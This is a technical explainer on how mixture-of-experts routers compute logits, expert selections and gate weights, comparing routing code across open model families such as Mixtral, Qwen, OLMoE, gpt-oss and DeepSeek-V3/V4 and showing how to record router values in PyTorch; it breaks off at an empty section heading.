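# Recording router logits and expert assignments in open mixture-of-experts models

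## What a mixture-of-experts router computes

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. Where an ordinary model has one block of weights, it has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, selects a few of them for each piece. This design lets developers add parameters, in the form of more experts, while the computation per piece of text stays about the same.

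*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the mixture-of-experts idea to work from 1991, in which each expert was a whole neural network and the mixture resembled an ensemble. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made the mixture a single layer inside a larger network, with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful ran for any input. The open mixture-of-experts models in the Mixtral, Qwen, OLMoE, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families still broadly follow that design.

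### The block that experts replace

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given point in the stack is its hidden state. The open model Mixtral has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*).

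Each layer does two things to the hidden state. First, attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. Then a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately, without looking at its neighbours. The layer adds both results to the existing state instead of overwriting it. If s is the state that enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x = Attention(s) + s

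s′ = FFN(x) + x

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block of a transformer layer with E feed-forward blocks, called experts, each with its own weights, and puts a router in front of them. Mixtral has eight experts in every layer and runs two per token. Because only the feed-forward part is multiplied and every token shares the attention weights, the model has 47 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Running only two experts reduces computation, but a machine that serves the model still has to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

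*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the common form of an expert as three matrices. Two of them expand the input. The expert passes one expansion through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two expansions element by element, and uses the third matrix to bring the product back to the original size. One of these matrices is called W_gate, which is easy to confuse with the router when reading model code, because programmers often call the router "the gate" as well. The paper treats the two as separate parts, and only the router determines which experts run.

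The router is much smaller than an expert. In Mixtral, each layer's router has 8 × 4,096 parameters, about 33,000, while each expert has roughly 176 million.

### One token, step by step

For example, a layer with four experts that runs two per token has E = 4 and k = 2. The layer receives a token's hidden state x after attention, so x already carries information about the surrounding text.

The router multiplies x by a matrix W that has one row per expert:

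h(x) = W·x

The result is a list of four numbers, the router logits. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state with one expert's row, so it is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that row. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) call the row the expert's centroid in *DeepSeekMoE*, which is a fair description because the router compares the token with one reference vector per expert. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

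Next, a softmax turns the logits into router scores, which are positive and sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The four exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and they add up to 12.12. Dividing each by the total gives scores of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. (Some model families use a different score function here.)

The layer then keeps only the k highest scores. It selects experts 1 and 2 for this token, so experts 3 and 4 do not run.

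The two selected scores sum to 0.83. Many models rescale them to sum to one, which gives gate weights of 0.61/0.83 ≈ 0.73 and 0.22/0.83 ≈ 0.27. Mixtral instead picks the two highest logits first and takes the softmax over those two alone. This gives the same weights because the full softmax's denominator cancels when the scores are rescaled.

ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that rescaling keeps the layer's output from shrinking when the router's scores are nearly flat and most of the probability falls on experts that don't run. With 128 experts and eight selected, flat scores would give the selected experts a total weight of 8/128, or about 0.06. Routers with and without rescaling are both common, so a gate weight of 0.22 in one model and 0.27 in another may come from identical router scores.

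Finally the layer runs the two selected experts on x, multiplies each output by its gate weight, and adds the results to the state:

s′ = 0.73 · FFN₁(x) + 0.27 · FFN₂(x) + x

The next layer repeats this procedure with its own router and experts, so expert 1 in layer 5 has no connection with expert 1 in layer 6. Two tokens in one sentence can pass through quite different experts, and so can the same word in two different sentences.

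Some models add one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. In the version that Dai and colleagues introduced, the layer adds the shared experts' outputs to the sum without a gate weight. Shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that is useful for all tokens, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. The router's values therefore don't reflect the shared experts' part of the layer's computation.

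### What the logits, the selection and the gate weights each reveal

A researcher can store the logits, the selected experts and the gate weights from this procedure. The table shows all three for the example, plus one column derived from the logits.

| Expert | Logit | Score | Selected | Gate weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | yes | 0.73 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | yes | 0.27 | +0.5 |
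| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | no | 0 | −2.0 |

An expert's margin is the distance between its logit and the k-th highest logit among the other experts. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the logits during training and used the margin to estimate how likely a fresh draw of noise was to move an expert into or out of the selection. The margin is just as useful for analyzing a trained model. Expert 3 missed selection by 0.5, so a slightly different context might have brought it in, while expert 4 was much further away. This difference is visible in the logits or the full list of scores, but a record of selected experts shows only that neither was chosen.

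Adding the same amount to all four logits changes nothing downstream, so logits of 12.0, 11.0, 10.5 and 9.0 would produce the same scores, selection and output. Differences between logits within one token are therefore meaningful, but comparing the raw level of a logit across tokens or layers is risky.

The selected experts are the most compact record and the most direct evidence of which experts the layer assigned to the token. For Mixtral, this record is 64 small integers per token across all 32 layers, compared with 256 logits. With a plain router like the one above, anyone who has the logits can sort them to recover the selection. But some routers add a correction bias before selecting, so the selected experts may not be those with the highest logits.

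Some models cap the number of tokens an expert can take from one batch, so even a correct record of the router's selection can name an expert that didn't process the token. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used such a cap. When an expert was full, the surplus tokens skipped it and went on to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens in the paper's experiments.

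The gate weights show how heavily the layer weighted each selected expert's output. Two tokens can both be routed to experts 1 and 2, one with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other with 0.95 and 0.05. Expert 2 contributes little in the second case, but a record of selections alone doesn't distinguish the two. Because a gate weight is only a multiplier, an expert with a weight of 0.27 can still contribute more than its partner if its output vector is much longer, and no router value captures that length. Gate weights also omit information about the unselected experts. Weights of 0.73 and 0.27 are enough to recover the 1.0 gap between the two selected experts' logits, but not the logits of the other two experts.

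### Why training balances the load

The gate weights also make the router trainable. Selecting an expert is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot pass a signal through it. But each expert's output is multiplied by its gate weight, which varies smoothly, so training can adjust the router through the weights.

Without correction, this training tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early receives more tokens, improves faster with the extra practice, and so receives even more. In a language model with 256 experts, Shazeer and colleagues found that without any correction the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity on test text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 39.8. Adding two balancing terms to the training objective reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times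 the average and perplexity to 35.6. Balancing also avoids hardware delays, since developers usually spread the experts over many processors and one overloaded expert holds up the rest.

The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training tries to reduce along with prediction error. In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer gave it, it reads:

loss = α · E · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average score the router gives expert i over the same batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective. The fractions fᵢ are counts, so training cannot adjust them directly. It can adjust the averages Pᵢ, and it pushes each one down in proportion to fᵢ, so the push is strongest for the busiest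 expert. When every expert has 1/E of the tokens and 1/E of the score, the sum equals 1/E and the loss equals α. If one expert receives every token and all of the score, the loss is E times as large.

Experts in a model trained this way can be specialised or interchangeable, because the loss depends only on averages over the batch. Suppose a model has four experts and selects one per token, and a batch is half Python code and half English prose. The router could send a quarter of the code and a quarter of the prose to each expert, or it could split the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the prose evenly between experts 3 and 4. Each expert receives a quarter of the tokens in both cases, and the loss is the same if the average scores match those shares.

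The batch over which the developer computes the averages does matter. If it contains only code, the even arrangement still has a loss of α, but under the divided one the shares become ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the loss doubles. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software computed the loss on small batches, often only a few sequences from a single source, and so unintentionally penalised specialisation by subject. They trained models that differed in this respect and found that experts clearly specialised in one domain only when the token shares were computed over the whole global batch. Prediction also improved modestly. In their smallest model, average perplexity fell from 8.167 to 8.038. The gain was almost the same when they computed the shares from a random sample of the global batch no larger than the small batch, which suggests that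 the gain came from the variety of text in the sample and not the number of tokens.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) extend the argument in *RouterInterp*, reasoning that if balancing on small batches forces tokens of one subject to spread over all the experts, each expert must receive tokens from many unrelated subjects. This seems sound, but how strongly it applies to a particular model depends on how the developer batched the data, and they note that the batch size for gpt-oss is unreported.

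### Why experts looked readable, and why open weights matter

Much of the interest in routing comes from a hope that it would make language models easier to understand. The values inside an ordinary network are decimals with no obvious units, but a mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few numbered experts, and Fedus and colleagues remark in their review that one can simply read off those integers. The name "expert" surely encouraged this hope. If the model works well because different experts handle different inputs, it seems natural that one would handle medical text, another mathematics and another stories.

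Early results encouraged this. Shazeer and colleagues listed the contexts that most strongly activated three experts in a translation model. One expert responded to words about research and innovation, another to the article "a" in phrases like "plays a critical", and a third to words for speed. These examples are striking, but they cover only three of 2,048 experts, all in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. In a later encoder-decoder model, researchers found clearer specialisation in the encoder than in the decoder, which writes the output and is the only half that Mixtral has.

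Dai and colleagues argued that a layer with only eight or sixteen experts has to pack very different kinds of knowledge into each one, and they proposed using more, smaller experts. Splitting each of sixteen experts into four, and selecting eight of the 64 instead of two of the sixteen, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than 4.4 billion. This gives a layer far more room to specialise, but a single expert's number may be less informative than the combination.

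Hash Layers, a design from 2021, assigns each token to an expert by a fixed random rule instead of learning the routing, and it performed competitively with learned routers. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore perform well without a router that sorts text by subject, so good performance is poor evidence that a model has one. Jiang and colleagues looked for subject experts in Mixtral and reported, with some surprise, that they saw no obvious ones.

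Answering such questions requires access to the model so that the router's values can be recorded. A hosted model normally returns text, sometimes with token probabilities. The router logits, expert selections and gate weights are computed inside the layers, and the server discards them once it has the next token. Nobody can reconstruct them from the text alone, because the router's input is a hidden state that depends on the weights of all the layers before it. A researcher who downloads a model can run any text through it and save these values as the layers compute them.

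## How the routing code differs between model families

The meaning of a saved router value depends on a few lines of code that differ between model families. In Mixtral, the Qwen models, OLMoE and gpt-oss, sorting the logits identifies the experts that the layer selected. Sorting fails for DeepSeek-V3 because its router adds a correction bias to the scores and rules out half of the experts before choosing. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, the logits don't affect which experts the model selects for text tokens, because it looks those experts up in a fixed table.

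### The families compared

Mixtral comes from the French company Mistral AI, Qwen from Alibaba, OLMoE from the Allen Institute for AI, gpt-oss from OpenAI, and the DeepSeek models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of the settings below are in the configuration files that each developer publishes with the weights. The DeepSeek-V3 row uses the defaults in *DeepSeek-V3*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for Transformers, the Python library that many researchers use to run open models. The DeepSeek-V4 rows use DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The expert counts exclude shared experts.

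| Model | Experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Score function | Gate weights renormalised | Dense layers without a router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none | softmax | yes | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 4 | softmax | no | none |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 64 | 8 | 8 | softmax | no | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | none | softmax | yes | none |
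| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | softmax | no | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none | softmax | yes | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | none | softmax | yes | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 1 | sigmoid | yes | first 3 of 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | square root of softplus | yes | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | square root of softplus | yes | none |

A dense layer has one ordinary feed-forward block and no router to record. The first three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers are dense, so each token produces 58 routing records, and the first record comes from the fourth layer. An analysis that numbers the records from one and treats those numbers as layer numbers will place every finding three layers too early.

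Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 scale the output of their shared experts separately for each token, unlike the design that Dai and colleagues introduced. In the Transformers code for Qwen1.5-MoE, the four shared experts form a single wide block. For each token, a separate learned vector produces a number, a sigmoid maps it to between 0 and 1, and the layer multiplies the block's output by the result. The DeepSeek models add the shared expert's output at full strength for every token. The 60 router logits in Qwen1.5-MoE don't include the scaling number, so a researcher who wants it has to save it separately.

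### Softmax before or after the selection

The Mixtral developers' own code selects the experts before applying the softmax, while the Transformers version applies the softmax first, then selects the experts and renormalises their weights. Qwen3's code uses the same order as the Transformers version, and gpt-oss's code selects first. The two orders provably give identical gate weights.

Let h₁, …, h_E be the logits for one token, and let Z be the sum of exp(hⱼ) over all E experts. The softmax score of expert i is

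pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Z

Z is the same positive number for every expert, and the exponential function always rises with its input. So pᵢ is larger than pⱼ exactly when hᵢ is larger than hⱼ, and the k highest scores belong to the same experts as the k highest logits. Call that set S. Renormalising the scores of the experts in S gives

wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ_{j in S} pⱼ = (exp(hᵢ) / Z) / (Σ_{j in S} exp(hⱼ) / Z) = exp(hᵢ) / Σ_{j in S} exp(hⱼ)

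The Z cancels, and what remains is the softmax over the selected logits alone.

The proof also shows that changing an unselected expert's logit doesn't affect the layer's output, as long as the expert stays out of the top k.

The result is exact for real numbers, but computers round them. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so logits of 5.00 and 5.01 both become 5.00. If the experts with these logits are tied for the last place, the choice depends on how the sorting routine is implemented, and two correct programs can differ in one of the experts they select. Such ties are a real possibility with 128 experts because the logits lie close together. The DeepSeek routers avoid most of these ties by computing the logits in 32-bit precision.

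The gpt-oss router computes its logits as h = W·x + b instead of W·x, where b contains a learned constant for each expert. The model code calls this constant a bias, but unlike DeepSeek's correction bias, it is part of the logit. It therefore affects the gate weight as well as the selection, and a saved logit already includes it.

### What changes without renormalisation

OLMoE and the two older Qwen models skip the division. Their gate weights are simply the selected experts' softmax scores, and they sum to some number M below one. The relation to the renormalised weights is

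gate weight of expert i = pᵢ = M · wᵢ

The layer adds the same mixture of experts as before, but scaled by M. M is at its minimum, k/E, when the router's scores are all equal, and approaches one when nearly all the probability lies on the selected experts. For OLMoE, M ranges from 8/64, or 0.125, up to one, so the strength of the routed contribution can vary by a factor of eight between tokens, before counting differences in the experts' outputs.

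When a router doesn't renormalise, experts that don't run still affect the result. With the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and two experts selected, raising the third logit from 0.5 to 0.9 isn't enough for expert 3 to be selected. A router that renormalises gives the two selected experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27 before and after the change. Without renormalisation, their weights drop from 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.57 and 0.21, because expert 3 has a larger share of the total.

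OLMoE's gate weights are slightly more informative than Qwen3's because they are not rescaled to sum to one. If the eight weights for a token in OLMoE sum to 0.4, the router placed 0.6 of its probability on the 56 experts it left out, which suggests that the choice was close. Qwen3's eight weights sum to one for every token, so this information is lost. A researcher can convert OLMoE's weights to Qwen3's kind by dividing them by their sum, but the reverse conversion requires the full set of logits.

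A threshold such as "gate weight above 0.2" doesn't carry over between the families, because the mean weight of a selected expert is always 1/8 in Qwen3 but can be as low as 1/64 in OLMoE. The `norm_topk_prob` flag in the Qwen and OLMoE configuration files controls whether the selected weights are renormalised to sum to one. If a model selects only one expert per token, renormalising would fix that expert's weight at one, and training couldn't adjust the router through it. *Switch Transformers* selects one expert per token and keeps the raw score for this reason.

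### DeepSeek-V3, line by line

DeepSeek-V2 used a softmax, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the move to a sigmoid along with a new way to balance the load. For each token the V3 router runs these steps:

```
h = W·x                                   256 logits
s = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))                     256 scores
c = s + b                                 add the correction bias
g = sum of the two highest c per group    8 group scores
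c = −∞ outside the 4 best groups          128 experts remain
S = the 8 experts with the highest c      the selection
w = s for the experts in S                the bias plays no part here
w = w / sum(w)                            renormalise
w = 2.5 · w                               scale
```

The sigmoid turns each logit into a score between 0 and 1 independently, so the scores don't sum to one, and twenty experts can all score above 0.9 for the same token. Unlike in a softmax router, adding the same amount to every logit changes the gate weights. Logits of 2 and 1 give renormalised weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but logits of 12 and 11 give 0.50 and 0.50 because both scores are almost exactly one.

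Next the router adds the correction bias b, one number per expert. This bias mostly replaces the auxiliary loss as the means of balancing load across experts. During training, DeepSeek lowers the bias of experts that receive too many tokens and raises the bias of experts that receive too few. The values are fixed once training ends and are released with the weights. V3 has 256 biases in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in total.

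The bias makes expert assignments harder to interpret. A token can be routed to an expert because the expert's row in the router's matrix matches the token well, or because the expert was rarely selected in training and its bias makes up for a weaker match. Each expert's bias is the same for every token, so it can't directly make the router favor that expert for code over prose. But it does change the score the expert needs to be selected, so when two experts have equal scores for a token, the router may select one and not the other.

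The router then divides the 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and scores each group by the sum of its two highest values of c. It keeps only the four highest-scoring groups. DeepSeek spread the experts over several machines during training, and this restriction was meant to reduce communication by sending each token to only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the general rule. With K experts and at most M machines per token, the router ranks machines by the sum of their K/M highest affinity scores. Here K = 8 and M = 4, so the router sums two scores.

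The report uses "affinity score" to mean the score before the bias is added, but the code sums the scores after adding the bias. A researcher who follows the report's wording instead of the code when reconstructing the routing will sometimes keep the wrong group.

The code sets c to minus infinity for experts in the groups that were not selected. Zero would not reliably exclude them, because c is a sigmoid score plus a bias, and a negative bias can make the sum negative. An excluded expert set to zero would then rank above an eligible one at −0.01.

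The router selects the eight experts with the highest c from the remaining 128. The Transformers version doesn't sort them, so the first expert in its output is not necessarily the top one. Comparing the gate weights shows which of the eight has the highest unbiased score, but that expert may not have had the highest c.

The router computes the gate weights from s, the scores without the bias. The bias term is "only used for routing", according to the report. It affects how often an expert runs but doesn't directly scale that expert's output. The router then divides the eight weights by their sum and multiplies them by 2.5, so they sum to 2.5 for every token and average about 0.31. The factor of 2.5 doesn't affect which experts are selected in that layer, and it cancels in any ratio between two gate weights.

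### An example in which the highest logits mislead

The effect of the bias is easiest to see in a layer with four experts, two of them selected, and no groups.

| Expert | Logit | Score | Bias | Score + bias | Selected | Renormalised weight | After scaling by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | yes | 0.547 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | no | 0 | 0 |
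| 3 | 0.32 | 0.58 | +0.02 | 0.60 | yes | 0.453 | 1.13 |
| 4 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | no | 0 | 0 |

Expert 2 has a higher logit and score than expert 3, but the bias reverses their order, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. Their weights are their unbiased scores divided by the sum of those scores, 0.70/1.28 = 0.547 and 0.58/1.28 = 0.453.

The highest logits alone don't identify the experts that DeepSeek-V3 selected. A researcher who saved only the logits and sorted them would report experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.538 (0.70/1.30) and 0.462 (0.60/1.30). These weights look normal and sum to one, so the researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the result.

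Groups can produce a larger upset, even with every bias at zero. Suppose a layer has six experts in three groups of two, keeps two groups and selects two experts:

- Group A has scores of 0.90 and 0.10, which sum to 1.00.
- Group B has 0.60 and 0.55, which sum to 1.15.
- Group C has 0.58 and 0.50, which sum to 1.08.

The router discards group A, including the expert that scored 0.90, far above all the others, and selects the experts that scored 0.60 and 0.58. The effect should be less extreme in the real model, because each group holds 32 experts and the router keeps half of the groups, but the router can still exclude a strong expert in a weak group.

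In V3, an expert's margin over the selection cut-off has to be calculated from the biased scores, and only within the surviving groups. An expert in a losing group missed selection because its group's total was too low, so the gap between its own score and the eighth-best expert's doesn't measure how close it came to being selected.

Other developers have adopted V3's design. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), a paper on training very large mixture-of-experts models, lists GLM-5 with 256 experts, eight selected per token, and a sigmoid, the same settings as DeepSeek-V3. A model with these settings may or may not also have the correction bias or the group limit, so anyone recording from one should check its code for both.

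### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released both versions of its next model, V4, on 24 April 2026, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The changes to the mixture-of-experts part are substantial for someone who records routing, although the *DeepSeek-V4* report calls them minor adjustments.

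V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function:

s = √( ln(1 + exp(h)) )

A logit of −2 gives a score of 0.36, a logit of 0 gives 0.83, and a logit of 10 gives 3.16. The sigmoid levels off at one, but this function keeps rising, roughly as the square root of the logit. It rises steadily everywhere, so without a bias it would select the same experts as a softmax or a sigmoid. The gate weights are another matter. Here are the renormalised weights that three functions give to a pair of selected experts, before any scaling:

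| Logits of the two experts | Softmax | Sigmoid | Square root of softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.62 and 0.38 |

A softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, so its first and last rows agree. The other two functions also depend on the level of the logits. V4's weights stay fairly even in all three rows. A gap of five logits would leave the weaker expert with almost no weight in Mixtral, but in V4 that expert still gets 0.41. Weights of 0.59 and 0.41 are therefore good evidence that the two logits were close in Mixtral, but poor evidence of this in V4. Differences in how evenly two families weight their experts mostly reflect their score functions.

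V4 keeps the correction bias but removes the group limit, as Hugging Face's documentation, *DeepSeek-V4*, confirms. Most layers therefore follow the V3 procedure without its group steps: compute the scores, add the bias, select the six experts with the highest results, gather their unbiased scores, renormalise and scale. MindStudio's *deepseek v4 adaptation design*, an engineering document on adapting the model to other software, lists the steps from the bias onwards in the same order.

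The scaling factor differs between V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The Hugging Face default is 1.5, which matches V4-Flash. *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* (2026), a page on a personal website that draws on the model's configuration file, lists 2.5 for V4-Pro. A researcher who computes V4-Pro's gate weights with the library default will get values that are all too small by the same factor, so it is safer to read the scaling factor from the configuration file that comes with the weights.

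DeepSeek also kept an auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, that prevents extreme imbalance within single sequences. Qiu and colleagues found that balancing over such a narrow range discourages experts from specialising in a domain. Because the weight is small and the bias does most of the balancing, V4 probably allows more specialisation than models that rely on a strong loss over small batches. This is a guess from the training recipe, and only routing records can test it.

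### Experts from a table of token IDs

The largest change from V3 to V4 is in the first three layers, which are dense in V3. V4 has a mixture-of-experts block in every layer, but in the first three, the token's ID (its number in the vocabulary) determines which experts process it. DeepSeek takes this idea from the 2021 Hash Layers design.

The rule is a table. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model*, the documentation of a separate implementation, describes one row per vocabulary entry and one column per selected expert. Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 129,280 entries, so with six experts per token, the table holds 775,680 expert indices for each layer. Training doesn't change these indices, and they come with the downloaded weights.

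The word "bank" therefore goes to the same six experts in layer 1 whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, and wherever the word appears in the text. Layers 2 and 3 also route words regardless of context, each using its own table. A spelling that the tokeniser treats as a separate entry, such as the capitalised word, has its own row and can go to a different set of six experts.

The learned router still operates in these layers, but it controls only the gate weights. It scores every expert, and the layer then takes the scores of the six experts that the table assigns to the token, renormalises them and scales them. The weights therefore depend on context. "Bank" always gets the same six experts, but the expert with the most weight may differ between the river sentence and the loan sentence. These layers have no correction bias because the experts do not compete for selection.

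Sorting the logits in these layers doesn't reliably show which experts ran. If the order of the logits were unrelated to the table, the six experts with the highest logits in V4-Flash would include, on average, only 36/256, or about 0.14, of an expert that actually ran. The real overlap could be higher, since training adjusts the scores of experts on the tokens they receive, but the highest logits still need not match the experts that ran.

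The fixed tables also affect studies of what drives routing. In a learned layer, a strong link between a token's identity and its experts reflects what the router learned, but in V4's first three layers the tables make that link perfect by design. Including these layers (3 of the 43 in V4-Flash, or 7%) in an average over all layers would inflate the apparent effect of token identity and hide part of any effect of topic. It is better to leave them out or analyze their gate weights separately.

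According to NVIDIA, the version of the model that accepts images uses scores in every layer to select experts for tokens that represent parts of an image, with a correction bias reserved for those tokens. The first three layers use the table only for other tokens, so the same router can look up one token's experts in the table and select the next token's by score.

When the training loss suddenly jumped during V4's training, DeepSeek switched for a while to what it calls Anticipatory Routing, in which the model processed the data with its current parameters but selected experts with parameters from some steps earlier. The *DeepSeek-V4* report credits this with breaking a cycle in which routing made extreme values worse. The finished model doesn't use Anticipatory Routing, so a researcher who runs a saved checkpoint through old training data will not necessarily reproduce the expert choices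 made during training.

### Which values are enough to reconstruct the selection

Someone who saves routing data may later want to use it to compute something else without rerunning the model. The data they need to save for this depends on the model family.

In Mixtral, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, the selected experts are those with the k highest logits, and a softmax over those k logits gives their gate weights. Recording the full list of logits is therefore enough to recover both, and the full list of softmax scores works equally well. For gpt-oss, recomputing the logits from saved hidden states requires the constant b as well as W.

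For OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2-MoE, the logits are also enough to recompute the routed experts' weights, but the softmax has to run over all the experts, and the selected weights should not be divided by their sum. In the two Qwen models, the shared expert's weight can't be computed from these logits.

For all these softmax families, expert assignments reconstructed from the logits can still be wrong when scores are nearly tied, if the file stores the logits in lower precision than the router used. Storing the selected experts alongside the logits avoids this problem and takes little extra space.

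Reconstructing expert selection in DeepSeek-V3 requires the logits, the layer's correction biases and the group settings (eight groups, four kept, two experts counted toward each group's score). The biases are in the downloaded weights, named `e_score_correction_bias` in the Transformers version, so a researcher who saved only the logits can usually still work out which experts were selected. Someone who saved both the logits and the selected experts doesn't need the biases, because the gate weights can be calculated from the sigmoid scores of the eight selected experts. A record of the selected experts and gate weights is enough to describe what the layer did, but without the logits it doesn't show how the other 248 experts scored.

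Reconstructing the routing in the learned layers of DeepSeek-V4 requires the logits and the biases, but no group settings. In the first three layers, the token IDs and the tables are enough to recover the selection for any text without running the model, but the gate weights still require the logits. For the version with images, the file also has to mark which tokens belong to an image, and the reconstruction has to use the image bias for those tokens.

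Recomputing V4's logits from saved hidden states takes an extra step because V4 carries four parallel copies of each token's hidden state from layer to layer, while an ordinary model carries one. NVIDIA describes how each layer combines the copies into a single vector before the feed-forward part, and the router receives that vector. Multiplying W by just one of the copies gives a result with the right shape, but the values are not the router's logits.

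## Recording router values in a PyTorch model

Most open models run in PyTorch, a library that builds a model out of modules. A module is an object with some weights and a forward function, which computes an output from an input. In Qwen3, the mixture-of-experts block is a module with two smaller modules inside it: `gate`, which is the router, and `experts`. The Transformers source file for this family, Hugging Face's *modular qwen3 moe* (2025), runs them one after the other. With shorter variable names, the two lines are:

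```python
_, weights, experts = self.gate(x)
output = self.experts(x, experts, weights)
```

The router returns three tensors. The block assigns the first, which the library calls `router_logits`, to an underscore, Python's convention for a value the program won't use. The second line uses the other two, the gate weights and the selected experts, and the model doesn't store them afterwards.

A researcher can save these values by turning on an output the library already offers, attaching a function to the router, or replacing the router with a modified copy. In the code below, `ids` holds the token IDs for a batch of texts, and `mask` has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token.

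### Switching on `output_router_logits`

The shortest method is a flag:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model.model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask,
                      output_router_logits=True)

values = out.router_logits   # a tuple, one tensor per routed layer
values[0].shape              # (texts × length, experts)
```

Mixtral, the Qwen-MoE models and OLMoE all have this flag. It returns one number per expert for each token and layer, but not the selected experts or the gate weights. The researcher has to reconstruct those using the model family's own routing rule.

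Hugging Face built the flag for training, where the auxiliary balancing loss needs the router's values. When the flag is on, calling the complete model with `model(...)` also computes this loss. If the call includes labels, the model multiplies the auxiliary loss by a coefficient and adds it to the prediction loss it returns. A script that records routing and calculates perplexity from the returned loss will therefore report too high a perplexity. In Hugging Face's default settings for Qwen2-MoE, the coefficient is 0.001 and the router selects four experts. A perfectly balanced router then has an auxiliary loss of 4, so the call adds 0.004 to the prediction loss and overstates perplexity by about 0.4%.

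The example avoids this by calling `model.model`, the stack of layers without the final prediction step. It returns the same router values but computes neither the auxiliary loss nor the next-token probabilities.

### Why the flag fails during generation

The connection to the loss causes more serious trouble when the model generates text. In *Evalutation of expert router logits simultanous to generation*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user ran a small PhiMoE model with 32 layers on the prompt "Hello world!". The user requested both the generated text and the router logits, and the program stopped with an error because two sizes that should have matched were 32 and 30.

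Another user traced the error to how models generate text. The first step processes the whole prompt, and each later step processes only the newest token, because the model has cached what attention needs from the earlier ones. In those later steps, each of the 32 layers returns one row of router values, 32 in total, while the attention mask still covers the whole text. The loss function calculates the number of layers by dividing the number of rows by the mask's length and rounding down. It then repeats the mask that many times and tries to match the result to the rows.

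The second user took 30 to be the length of the text, but generation from such a short prompt would have failed well before that. A length of five tokens gives the same message, because 32/5 rounds down to 6 and six copies of a five-token mask have 30 rows. At a length of four, 32/4 is exactly 8, so the sizes match and the function returns a number, but it is meaningless because the function has treated 32 layers with one token each as eight layers with four tokens each. A run that doesn't crash may therefore still have computed a meaningless loss, although the router values are unaffected.

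Mixtral had the same problem. LeonardoEmili's change, *Disable Mixtral `output_router_logits` during inference*, fixed it by setting the flag to false at every generation step. With that code, requesting router logits while generating with Mixtral returns no logits and raises no error.

The reliable method is to generate first and then run the finished text through the model in one pass:

```python
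text = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=200)
out = model.model(input_ids=text, output_router_logits=True)
```

The second call has to receive the generated text. The forum user's workaround passed in only the prompt, so it recorded nothing about the generated tokens. The second call also produces one more record than generation did, because generation stops before the model processes the last token.

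### Why DeepSeek-V3 has no flag

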